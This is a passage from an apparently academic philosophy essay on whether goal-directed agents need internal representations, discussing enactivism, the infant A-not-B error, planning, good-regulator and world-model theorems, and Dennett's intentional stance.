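During the action, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and get round obstacles. The guest adjusts to an uneven pavement and would take another street if the usual one were closed. Philosophers have long treated such flexibility as a sign of purpose. Barandiaran and Rama place more emphasis than is usual on what happens when the action is over.

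After succeeding, the agent should stop and move on to something that makes sense given what it has achieved. Once the guest has found the ginger ale, they look for the glass, then take both and go to talk to a friend. If the guest kept collecting bottles, we would have reason to doubt that the drink had been the goal.

After a failure, the agent can repeat the action, adjust it or try something else. A darts player adjusts the next throw, while the guest who can't find something in the fridge goes to the shop. An agent that repeats an action may still have a goal if the goal calls for repetition, as when someone knocks several times on a door. Repetition counts against having a goal if the results make no difference to what the agent does, as with a faulty washing machine that runs the same programme over and over.

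The agent can also give up a goal. If the café has no ginger ale either, the guest may settle for the iced tea and join the others. The guest then abandons one goal but still pursues the goal of having a drink with friends. For Barandiaran and Rama, a system that merely halts, or records that it has failed, has not abandoned a goal. Abandoning a goal leaves some trace, such as frustration or relief, and changes what the agent does next.

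An agent does not have to go through all of this each time. A guest who finds ginger ale in the fridge never needs the shop. But the other possibilities must in some way already be present in the action, so that the guest would have gone on to the shop if the fridge had been empty. The marble lacks this structure. If a twig stops it, it cannot try another route or give up the bottom of the bowl for something else.

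The requirements seem too strict in at least one case. Barandiaran and Rama list a person who compulsively checks a locked door as an example of blind repetition. But the person seems to be trying to make sure the door is locked, and no amount of checking feels like enough. It would be more natural to say that the behaviour has a goal and that the person cannot register having reached it.

They also propose a measurable sign of genuine purpose: 1/f noise, or pink noise, in behaviour, a pattern in which slower fluctuations are stronger. Some studies of intentional action have found this pattern, but it also occurs in ordinary electronic components, so it could not by itself show that something has a goal.

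### Searching in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that infants aged 8 to 12 months make very reliably. An adult shows an infant a toy, hides it at place A and lets the infant find it. After at least three such trials, the adult hides the toy at B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant looks for it at A.

Older infants need a longer delay to make the mistake, about 5 seconds at 10 months compared with 3 seconds at 8 months. More trials at A also make the error more likely. The classic form of the error disappears at around 12 months, but researchers have produced it in older children under different conditions, and in cats, dogs and horses.

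Jean Piaget, who made the error famous, thought that infants of this age do not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do to find it. On his account, an infant who has found the toy at A treats searching there as the way to get it back. This account explains why infants grow out of the error, but it fits several later findings badly. Infants who sit during the earlier trials and stand for the trial at B do much better, although standing up should not teach them anything about objects. Infants also do not reliably make the error when experimenters measure where they look instead of where they reach. In 1999 Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues produced the error without hiding anything, by drawing infants' attention to one of two lids in plain view.

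Thelen, Schöner and colleagues (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the error by how infants plan a reach, not by what they believe about the toy. Their model is a field of activation over the possible directions of reaching. The more activation a direction has, the closer the infant is to reaching that way. Schöner, in *Dynamic Field Theory*, gives the general equation for such fields:

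τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + S(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

Here u(x,t) is the activation of direction x at time t, and τ determines how quickly it changes. Without input, activation settles at the negative resting level h. In this task, the input S comes from the sight of the two hiding places, the hiding of the toy and a memory of earlier reaches. The integral adds up the influence of all the other directions, x′. The function σ is close to 0 when activation is negative and close to 1 when it is positive, so only active directions influence the others. The function w makes neighbouring directions support one another and distant ones suppress one another. If the input is strong enough, it can create a peak of activation, an attractor of the field, that sustains itself after the input has gone.

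A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could produce the error. Suppose there are only two directions, A and B, and the infant reaches in whichever direction has more activation at the end of the delay. Let τ be 2 seconds and h be −10. Seeing the hiding places adds 3 to each direction, and the memory of earlier reaches adds 1.5 to A, so A is at −5.5. Watching the adult hide the toy adds 5 to B, which raises it to −2. Once the toy is out of sight, B falls back towards −7, and its activation after t seconds is −7 + 5e^(−t/2). After 1 second, B is at about −4.0, which is above A, so the infant reaches correctly. After 3 seconds, B is at about −5.9, which is below A, so the infant mistakenly reaches towards A.

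The change from right to wrong comes at about 2.4 seconds. If the infant has searched at A only once or twice, so that memory adds 0.5 instead of 1.5, the change comes at about 4.6 seconds. Standing up could have a similar effect, because the memory of reaching while seated matches the new posture less well.

For an older infant, h might be −5. Hiding the toy now takes B above zero, and B begins to support itself. If this support adds 3, B settles at +1 when the toy is out of sight, while A stays below zero. The infant will then reach correctly however long the delay. Thelen and colleagues also modelled development by raising the resting level. In the simplified version, a younger infant would still make the error after a very long delay. Barandiaran and Rama report that real infants do not, presumably because the memory of earlier reaches fades as well.

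The model explains the effects of delay, practice and posture better than Piaget did, and it uses the same process for correct and incorrect reaches. It may also explain why some younger infants avoid the error. Barandiaran and Rama say that younger infants cannot yet get to either hiding place, but Clearfield and colleagues reported in 2006 that those who can reach do so correctly. Their early reaches may be too variable to leave a strong memory of A.

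It is less clear how much the model supports enactivism. Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001), in *An embodied theory in search of a body*, asked how embodied the model was, given its aims. The equation contains no arm or trunk, and a change of posture can enter it only as a change in the input. The older infant's peak at B also looks like a representation, because it lasts when nothing in view distinguishes B from A, and the infant uses it to reach for the right place.

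The field does not explain why reaching for A is a mistake, because the activation follows the equation whichever way the infant reaches. Barandiaran and Rama locate the mistake in a conflict between a habit of reaching for A and the goal of getting the toy. There is some evidence that infants have this goal. If an experimenter moves the box at A while an infant is reaching for it, the infant changes course. After searching in the wrong place, infants look more at the people around them, which suggests that they had expected to find something. According to experimental psychologists who spoke to Barandiaran and Rama, infants sometimes then go straight on to B, but there are few published records of what they do after a failed search, and the account depends heavily on this.

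The infant's expectation is also awkward for an enactivist. If the infant is surprised to find nothing at A, something about the infant before the search did not match the outcome. Barandiaran and Rama describe this as a lack of coordination between patterns of looking and moving. But looking and moving can be uncoordinated without either being wrong about where the toy is. An expectation that the toy is at A is wrong if the toy is at B, which makes it look like a descriptive representation.

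### Do constraints represent goals?

Goals in Barandiaran and Rama's sense easily meet one of Ward's conditions for directive representation, because they are supposed to hold an outcome fixed while behaviour varies.

But an attractor is a fact about where the agent and its surroundings would go from various starting points. It is no more a state inside the agent than the bottom of the bowl is part of the marble. Barandiaran and Rama also deny that goals have to be earlier events that trigger behaviour. So an attractor on its own is the wrong sort of thing to be an internal representation.

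The more useful question is what keeps the attractor in place. Nearly everything around the guest changes between the fridge, the shop and the café, but the guest still wants ginger ale, so something about the guest must have stayed the same. If a slight change to it would make the guest look for ginger beer instead and affect little else, it would also meet Ward's other condition, making a specific contribution. The activity that gives a fly its bearing seems to be a state of this kind.

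There may also be no such separate state. The goal might depend on so many features of the guest's brain and habits that changing any of them would change much of the guest's other behaviour. The guest would then have a goal without a directive representation of it, at least in Ward's sense. The answer could differ from one goal to another, and experiments are a better way to find it than the general theory of attractors.

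Barandiaran and Rama hold that the whole course of a goal-directed action, including what the agent would do after a failure, has to be implied at every moment. They remark that behaviourists may call whatever implies this course a disposition, cognitivists may call it a representation of future or merely possible states, and enactivists may treat it as a "virtuality", something real that has not become actual. They also write that constraints need not be explicitly encoded, which is weaker than saying that they never are.

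This is a substantial concession, because an account that allows all these readings cannot be used to show that goals exist without representation. The account also requires representationalists to accept that one can say what it is to pursue a goal, and describe how agents do it, before deciding whether anything inside the agent has content. The word "virtuality" does little to settle the question. It means that the trip to the shop was already possible while the guest was looking in the fridge, but it does not explain why the guest would make that trip next rather than another possible one.

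### Absent and abstract things

Enactivists have the most to explain when an agent's surroundings offer little guidance. In 1994 Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that opponents of representation had relied on examples that were not sufficiently "representation-hungry". In all of them, something in the environment could guide behaviour in place of an inner stand-in. Brooks's can-collecting robot fits this description, since it always had a table or a can to sense.

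Clark and Toribio's harder cases involve thinking either about what is absent, including things that will never exist, or about things that have little physically in common. *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* gives the example of everything that belongs to the Pope. No pattern of light or sound distinguishes the Pope's belongings from other people's, so it is hard to see how someone could respond to them as a group without some inner state that classifies them.

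Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin replied in 2014 that imagining something absent could consist in re-enacting and recombining past experiences. If perceiving does not involve representation, re-enacting it need not either. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, objects that direct perception seems to require the presence of the thing perceived. Memory creates a further difficulty, because a person may remember the walls of a childhood home as blue when they were green. This is a mistake about those particular walls, and describing the memory as a re-enacted experience does not explain why its accuracy should depend on them.

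### Long-term plans

Schlosser thinks planning would be a problem for enactivists even if they could explain all thought about absent and abstract things. Such thought happens at a particular time, but a plan has to guide what a person does later. Suppose someone decides to take a beach holiday in April. Over the following weeks, they choose a country, compare flights and book a room. Something has to connect the decision with these later actions, and the obvious candidate is an intention that represents what the person is going to do.

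Schlosser supports this by arguing against the alternatives. Many enactivists explain skilled behaviour by affordances, the opportunities for action that a creature can perceive in its surroundings, as when a chair offers a place to sit. But the planner's surroundings may have nothing to do with beaches for weeks. Mentally repeating the original deliberation would not explain much either, since people who get up early to catch a plane do not usually go over their reasons for travelling. Nor can habit explain a plan that is new to the person, such as taking a master's degree.

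Dispositions are more promising, and Schlosser allows that they may be enough for very simple intentions. For example, deciding to invite a friend to dinner when she appears at work might amount to acquiring a disposition to ask her then. But he argues that the holiday plan is too vague for this, because at first there are no particular actions the person could be disposed to perform.

That argument is too quick, because someone with the holiday plan may already be disposed to look at flights, ask friends about beaches and turn down other invitations for April. An opponent of representation can say that the intention is this whole set of dispositions. But the opponent must then explain why these dispositions belong and change together. If the person decides on mountains instead of beaches, the searches and the questions to friends all change. A single underlying state that coordinated these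 changes would meet Ward's test. Schlosser's argument is therefore stronger against loose collections of dispositions than against dispositions in general, but the dispositions it doesn't rule out look a lot like representations.

Schlosser makes a similar case against treating intentions as attractors. If the attractor belongs to the agent together with its surroundings, it will not last, because the surroundings keep changing between the decision and the holiday. If it belongs to the agent alone, it must be either a disposition or a representation, and he has already ruled out dispositions. The first half of this dilemma is a little unfair to enactivists, since some surroundings are quite stable. A ticket on the fridge and a partner who keeps mentioning the trip can help a plan survive, although someone has to make the plan before buying the ticket.

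Schlosser also thinks that the argument threatens the modest view that plans require representations but skilled behaviour does not. People mostly type, drive or play chords for some larger purpose, and he doubts that a plan could guide these skills unless they were representational too. This part is less convincing, because a sailor's intention to reach a harbour guides the rudder, although the rudder represents nothing. A plan could likewise start and adjust a skill even if some parts of the skill represent nothing.

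### The ecological replies

*Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* offers the most ambitious enactivist reply. It denies any sharp line between simple skills and higher thought. Higher thought differs in how far it reaches in space and time, and people achieve this reach by fitting smaller activities into larger ones within an environment full of tools and shared practices. When people build a house, for example, the plans, the half-finished walls and the other workers all indicate what to do next, so no builder needs an inner model of the whole project. The paper admits that it does not address every dimension of the challenge.

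Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin, in *Distal Engagement*, are sympathetic to this approach but think it leaves a gap. They discuss a related proposal by Ludger van Dijk and Erik Rietveld, on which people carry out long projects by staying attuned to a situation as it unfolds, without representing either the goal or the route. The proposal does not explain why the same surroundings come to invite different actions when a person's skills have not changed. After deciding to save for a house, for example, someone may be less inclined to accept an invitation to a new restaurant because their intention has changed, even though the restaurant is the same and they still know how to eat there.

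Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin argue that people learn to coordinate present actions with a distant goal, a skill they call "distal engagement", by learning to talk about what they intend. On their account, an intention is not an inner object that causes behaviour, though people treat it as one because of how their communities use language. When people say, aloud or silently, that they are going to buy a house, they hold themselves to it, and different things begin to stand out to them.

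Talking, writing lists and making promises do help people stick to plans, and it is hard to imagine anyone saving for a pension without them. But Schlosser questions the order of explanation. Following Michael Tomasello and colleagues, he argues that children could not learn a language unless they could already plan things with others. Enactivists can answer that rolling a ball back and forth with a parent requires much less than a plan for next April. Such early cooperation might come first, and language might then gradually extend it.

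The appeal to language cannot explain how animals and infants cope with things that are absent. Practices and tools also do little to explain the flies that remembered the wind or the rats that had been put off their food, since neither the wind nor the food was there during the test. These animals retain far less than a plan, but they do retain something that their current surroundings do not supply.

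For human plans, the replies work best when people can rely on others and on objects for much of the reminding, as on a building site, and less well when someone keeps a plan private. Suppose a woman decides in January to resign in June, tells nobody, writes nothing down and carries on as usual. A colleague at the next desk has made no such decision, but their surroundings are the same and they may behave in much the same way for months. In June the woman resigns, by letter if her manager is away and in person if not.

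Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin could say that her decision was a piece of silent speech that changed what stood out to her. But the change has to last for five months, lead to different actions in different circumstances, and concern resigning rather than asking for a pay rise. It has to meet these requirements whether we call it a changed sensitivity or a representation.

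## Whether competent agents must contain a model of their world

Enactivists can often redescribe a remembered direction or a private plan as a changed sensitivity, because a single example usually allows more than one description. A mathematical proof that every sufficiently competent agent must contain a model of its surroundings might be more decisive, because nobody could then explain that degree of competence without a model. Several theorems are supposed to show that such a model is necessary, but they differ a good deal in what they mean by "model" and "contain".

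### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that competent agents must contain a model of their world is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded from their theorem that a brain must form models of its environment as it learns if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator does well if the outcomes vary little. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more spread out.

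Suppose that when it is cold outside, a regulator sometimes turns on the heating, which brings the room to 20 degrees, and sometimes does not, which leaves the room at 15. If 20 is the more common outcome overall, always heating when it is cold would make the outcomes more uniform, so this regulator is not the best possible. A best possible regulator could still choose at random between two actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same state in the same way.

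This is all the theorem proves. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states. But *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that the function can be constant, in which case the regulator does the same thing whatever state the system is in. A regulator also counts as good if the outcome hardly varies, so a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 °F would qualify.

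The proof also assumes that the regulator responds directly to the state of the system. Richard Kennaway, commenting on that explanation, objects that an ordinary thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and not the weather or draughts that disturb it. Other commenters reply that one could treat the process as a series of steps, with each temperature reading as the starting point for the next. That may extend the theorem to thermostats, but it doesn't strengthen the conclusion.

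John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator has to receive information in two stages, learning its task only at the second, and it has to have a reason to store as little as possible. A courier who studies a town before learning the delivery address is in this position. If the address will always be the station, one route is enough, but if it could be anywhere, the courier has to remember the layout. Wentworth proves that, given a rich enough range of possible tasks, the smallest memory that still allows the best choices is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the states the system might be in. This is much closer to an internal representation, because the agent stores and later uses it. But real agents rarely make the best possible choices or store the minimum.

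### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every regulator but relies heavily on an observer. They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that change in steps. At each step, the agent's internal state determines an action. The environment changes in response and produces a sensor reading, which helps determine the agent's next internal state. The agent need not sense everything about its environment.

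An observer chooses a good set, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as acceptable. For a thermostat meant to keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, the good set is every combination in which the room is within that range. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty collection of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

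In a simple version with invented details, the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater off if the room is at 24 degrees or above, turns it on if the room is at 20 or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. One regulating set contains the states in which the heater is on and the room is at 20 to 23, and those in which the heater is off and the room is at 21 to 24. If the heater is on at 23, the room warms to 24 and the heater goes off. If the heater is off at 21, the room cools to 20 and the heater comes on.

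The observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. If R is the regulating set, the belief for internal state x is

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

The thermostat "believes" that the environment is in one of the states y that R pairs with x. When the heater is on, it believes that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. Someone who held this belief, heated the room and then read 24 would conclude that the room was at 24 degrees. The thermostat switches off, and the belief attributed to it becomes "between 21 and 24", which is less precise than the reading allows. Virgo and colleagues permit this because they allow an agent to forget, as long as its new belief does not rule out anything that its old belief and the evidence leave open.

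They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently in this way and always imply that its goal is met. The proof is short because requiring that the machines never leave the regulating set is the same as requiring that the beliefs update consistently.

But the observer supplies much of this interpretation. The same thermostat also stays within a larger regulating set, with the heater on at 19 to 24 degrees and off at 20 to 25. If the observer picks that set, the thermostat believes something different when it is heating, although nothing about it has changed. The observer also chose the norm, and the thermostat would still be a good regulator if anything from 10 to 30 degrees counted as acceptable. Following Dennett's account of the intentional stance, Virgo and colleagues stress that these goals and beliefs belong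 to the observer as much as to the agent. They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible exist in the system.

Some of these models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state. Similarly, a wooden dummy thermostat is a good regulator in a room that stays between 19 and 25 degrees by itself. An observer can attribute to the dummy the true belief that the room is in that range, but this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in. The beliefs attributed to the detective would change to reflect what the detective has learned. They place many of the simple robots and simulated agents that seem to work without models somewhere between these extremes.

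So the theorem holds for every regulator partly because it requires so little of some of them. It doesn't show that a thermostat contains anything that stands for the temperature and is used because it does. Virgo and colleagues see some affinity with enactivism, since their models arise from the dynamics and don't explain them. They also suggest that the good set might be all the states in which the system still exists. That would give an enactivist a norm that doesn't depend on the observer's preferences, though the observer would still choose the regulating set, and with it the beliefs.

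### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask how much a capable agent's behaviour reveals about its environment. In their setup, the environment has a finite number of states, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a "world model" as a set of estimates of these probabilities that are accurate to within some margin.

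The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal can be to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such subgoals, or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.5, for example, it succeeds at each of these goals at least half as often as the best possible agent would.

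Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door then closes again. The agent commits to one of two goals by raising an arm, then presses the button ten times. If it raised its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it raised its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.

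The chance of at most two openings in ten is about 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is about 65 per cent. The best possible agent will therefore raise its right arm when k is 0, 1 or 2 and its left arm when k is 3 or more. An observer who knows the goals and sees the agent switch arms at k = 3 can estimate the probability as 3/10 without seeing the agent press anything. The estimate is rough, because the switch would come at the same place if the true probability were 0.35, but more attempts would make it more precise.

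Each attempt adds two subgoals, getting to the button and pressing it, and then obtaining the right result. The opening movement adds one more, so a goal with 50 attempts has a depth of 101. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. This is also the standard deviation of the proportion of successes in 50 attempts. If δ rises to 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.10. An agent that does only half as well as possible on long enough goals can still reveal a good deal about its environment. But for a rare event with P = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so even the best agent at this depth need not reveal that the event can happen.

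The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no useful bounds on the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. To open a door at the next step, an agent has to know which button is most likely to open it, but not how likely that is. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Brooks's can-collecting robot, or perhaps a bacterium that decides from moment to moment whether to tumble.

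Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition on failure rates. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. This suggests that the result does not require agents to be equally competent at every goal, although the test environment was tiny.

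The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and never chooses at random, that the environment's transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption excludes death, because a dead agent cannot become alive again. It may be only a mathematical convenience, but because of it the theorem as it stands does not describe the precarious agents that enactivism starts from.

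### Extensions and doubts

Later papers remove some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment. This version requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could otherwise toss a coin at every either-or goal, achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to recover the probabilities.

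In the extension to partly hidden environments, the goals concern the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell, an odd feature that Cifuentes discusses. After the first movement, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time. If the goals instead concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. In the extreme case where everything looks the same to it, there would be nothing for it to know. The theorem therefore depends on someone who can specify goals in terms of the real world and check whether the agent has met them.

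Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of test goals. The more important result for representation is that if an agent cannot see everything and has to bet on what will happen, its memory must, with some tolerance for error, distinguish between pasts that lead to different predictions. For example, if two corridors look alike but only one leads to food, an agent that bets well on finding food must remember something about which corridor it entered. This result concerns the agent's internal state, not only what an observer can infer from its choices. But it applies only to distinctions that the tests probe, so the agent can forget which corridor it is in if no goal depends on it.

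Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether the theorem's competence condition is realistic. They prove that no agent that is less than optimal and responds only to the current state and the goal can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every depth. Small weaknesses can add up quickly: an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each of 100 independent subgoals does only about 37 per cent as well as possible on the whole sequence.

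Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may behave as if it has accurate expectations about logging in and submitting an order, but quite wrong ones about pages it never needs. If the agent passes their test for a transition, its choices determine an accurate estimate of that transition's probability. For transitions where it fails, any model reconstructed from its behaviour will differ from the real environment. The test takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent against known probabilities but cannot discover unknown ones. Accurate expectations about only some transitions seem a more realistic picture of capable agents than one complete model. It is therefore risky to infer that an agent has a model of everything around it because it succeeds at some long tasks.

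### Recovering a model and using one

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem in *General agents contain world models* establishes only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. The title suggests a model that the agent can consult, but "world model" has become a loose term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that even a policy for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter, and requires an internal belief about the possible states of the world and a mechanism for updating it. Richens and colleagues do not prove that agents have world models in this stricter sense.

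Two agents could follow the same policy at the door but work differently inside. One stores the number 0.3 and uses it to calculate which branch of each goal is more likely to succeed. The other has a list, with "right arm" written next to 0, 1 and 2 and "left arm" next to the numbers from 3 to 10. They make identical choices, so an observer recovers the same estimate from both. Only the first has a state that stands for the door's probability and is used because it does. Changing the stored 0.3 to 0.6 would adjust all of that agent's choices about the door together. Getting the same effect in the other agent would require rewriting the entries for 3, 4 and 5 separately.

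The list is a somewhat better candidate for a representation than tree rings, because the agent uses the entries to choose actions. But each entry only links a goal to a movement. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) draws a related distinction between the information a system has and the computation it performs when it argues that reasoning does not require a world model.

A representationalist can reply that lists are feasible only in small examples. According to Cifuentes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. No physical agent could store a separate answer for each goal. An agent that handles a very wide range of goals must therefore compress what it has learned, and it can do this efficiently by storing facts about the environment and working out the answers from them. Wentworth's result also supports this reply,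 since it derives a stored model from the need to limit storage.

This is a good reason to expect that very general agents use something like a model, but it isn't a proof. An agent might instead rely on a large collection of overlapping shortcuts, especially if it is competent only in some areas. Finding out which it uses requires examining its internal workings. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some trained networks plan, but their own method uses only the agent's choices, so it can't distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up its actions in a list.

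### Where the goal comes from

A model of the world is not itself a representation of a goal, even if an agent uses it. The number 0.3 describes how the door behaves, and is equally useful to an agent that wants the door open and one that wants it shut. In the terms used earlier, it is descriptive, not directive. The beliefs in Virgo and colleagues' theorem are also descriptive, because they are about the environment, and the good set specifies the goal separately.

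In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, whoever runs the test writes the goal as a formula and gives it to the agent as an input, much as a user gives an AI agent an instruction. The formula may well pass Ward's test for a directive representation, since the same formula leads to different actions in different circumstances and a small change to it can change the outcome. But if it does, the agent represents its goal because Richens and colleagues defined the agent as something that receives one. They have not proved that an agent needs such an input to have a goal.

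The method also requires the assumption that the agent is trying to succeed. Only on that assumption can an observer who sees the agent raise its left arm infer that "at most k" is the more likely result. If the agent were trying to fail, the same movement would suggest the opposite. Richens and colleagues present their result as completing a set of three methods. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the environment, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and their own method derives a model from a policy and a goal. Each method requires two of the three (policy, goal and model), so behaviour alone gives neither the model nor the goal.

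The theorem also doesn't explain why missing the goal should be a failure for the agent. The failure rate compares the agent's success with that of the best possible agent, according to a formula someone else chose. An agent could have a very low failure rate on thousands of goals without having anything of its own at stake in them.

### What enactivists have to concede

Enactivists do have to give up one ambitious claim, that an agent could pursue a very wide range of long-term goals without having absorbed detailed information about how its environment responds to its actions. Brooks's idea of using the world as its own model does not help, because the either-or goals require the agent to commit before its first attempt. It has not yet seen how often the door will open, so whatever makes it choose well must already be in the agent.

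They can reasonably reply that animals are seldom in this position. An animal unsure about a door can usually try it a few times and change its mind if the first attempts go badly. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn some things as they go in environments too hard to model in advance. But an agent that learns from its attempts and then chooses well has acquired the information by then, so the reply is more about when the agent gets the information than whether it needs it.

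Enactivists can keep their account of simpler agents, since neither a bacterium nor Brooks's robot comes close to the competence the theorem requires. They can also still claim that norms come from self-maintenance, because these theorems take the standard of success as given. Even Hutto and Myin need not accept content because of the proof. They already allow that basic minds carry information in the sense of covariance, and a policy from which someone can calculate probabilities may carry no more than that. Their position would be harder to defend for an agent in which researchers had found a separate state that the agent used to predict the results of its actions, and that could be inaccurate about those results.

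## What would count as intentionality in a system

An observer might be able to infer from an agent's choices how often a door opens, even if nothing in the agent is about the door. We therefore need a criterion for intentionality, the property of being about something. The philosopher Franz Brentano made intentionality the mark of the mental in 1874. Schlicht and Starzak (2019), in *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, point out that ordinary relations such as kicking require both things to exist, whereas someone can want to meet Santa Claus even though he doesn't exist.

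People who disagree about which systems have intentionality often use the word for different things. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, separates directedness from content and thinks a state can have either without the other. Other philosophers ask what makes something an agent, and the answer may be neither directedness nor content.

### Predicting a system as if it were rational

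Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent, and that there is nothing more to having them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes this method, the intentional stance, alongside two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes only that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer works out what the thing ought to believe and want given its situation, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

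Successful prediction from the intentional stance seems too weak a test of intentionality, because a lectern would pass it. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, and then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new from the prediction, since we chose the beliefs to fit what we already knew it would do. With a chess computer, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

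The thermostat is harder to classify, because an engineer can easily predict its behavior without mentioning beliefs. A sufficiently clever Martian might predict people using only physics, which would suggest that people have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martian would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, many different finger movements and words would have had the same effect on the market. Predicting the particular movements leaves out what these alternatives have in common. So observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works doesn't depend on their choice.

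In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett favours a stricter test, under which we should explain behaviour by goals only if the goal unites cases that don't share a single mechanism. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does. An animal could pass, since it might get food by digging, chasing or waiting, and these may have little in common except that they lead to food.

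The door-opening agent that works from a list is a sharper counterexample to Dennett's criterion than the lectern. It makes the same choices as the agent that stores a probability and calculates, so the intentional stance predicts both equally well, and Dennett has to credit them with the same beliefs. He can reply that no list would be long enough for a very versatile agent, and he does think that success over a wide range severely constrains what is inside a believer. But on this view the right kind of inner state only probably accompanies belief, whereas representationalists think that belief consists in it. Shea also notes, in *Representation and Agency*, that purely behavioural accounts require an agent to be fairly coherent, while realists about representation need not. If an agent's goals changed every few seconds, its behaviour might show no pattern, even though it represented each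 goal while pursuing it.

Dennett also explains why it seems wrong to say that a thermostat has beliefs about heat. Its state is about a boiler only because someone connected it to one, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers gave the thermostat a camera that could recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel. It would then be much harder to connect to a water tank without changing its organisation. Its states would be more definitely about rooms and heat, so aboutness comes in degrees on this account.

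### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made by whoever is asking. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of an agent into four conditions (a boundary, a source of action, a goal and adaptation) and argue that anyone applying any of the four must first make a choice.

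Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the investigator draws its boundary, that is, on which variables they include. A person using a stick, for example, could count as one system with the stick or without it. To identify the source of an action, Abel and colleagues draw on *Discovering Agents*, a paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues that defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat seems to fail this test, because if the heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But the thermostat together with an engineer who would rewire it might pass.

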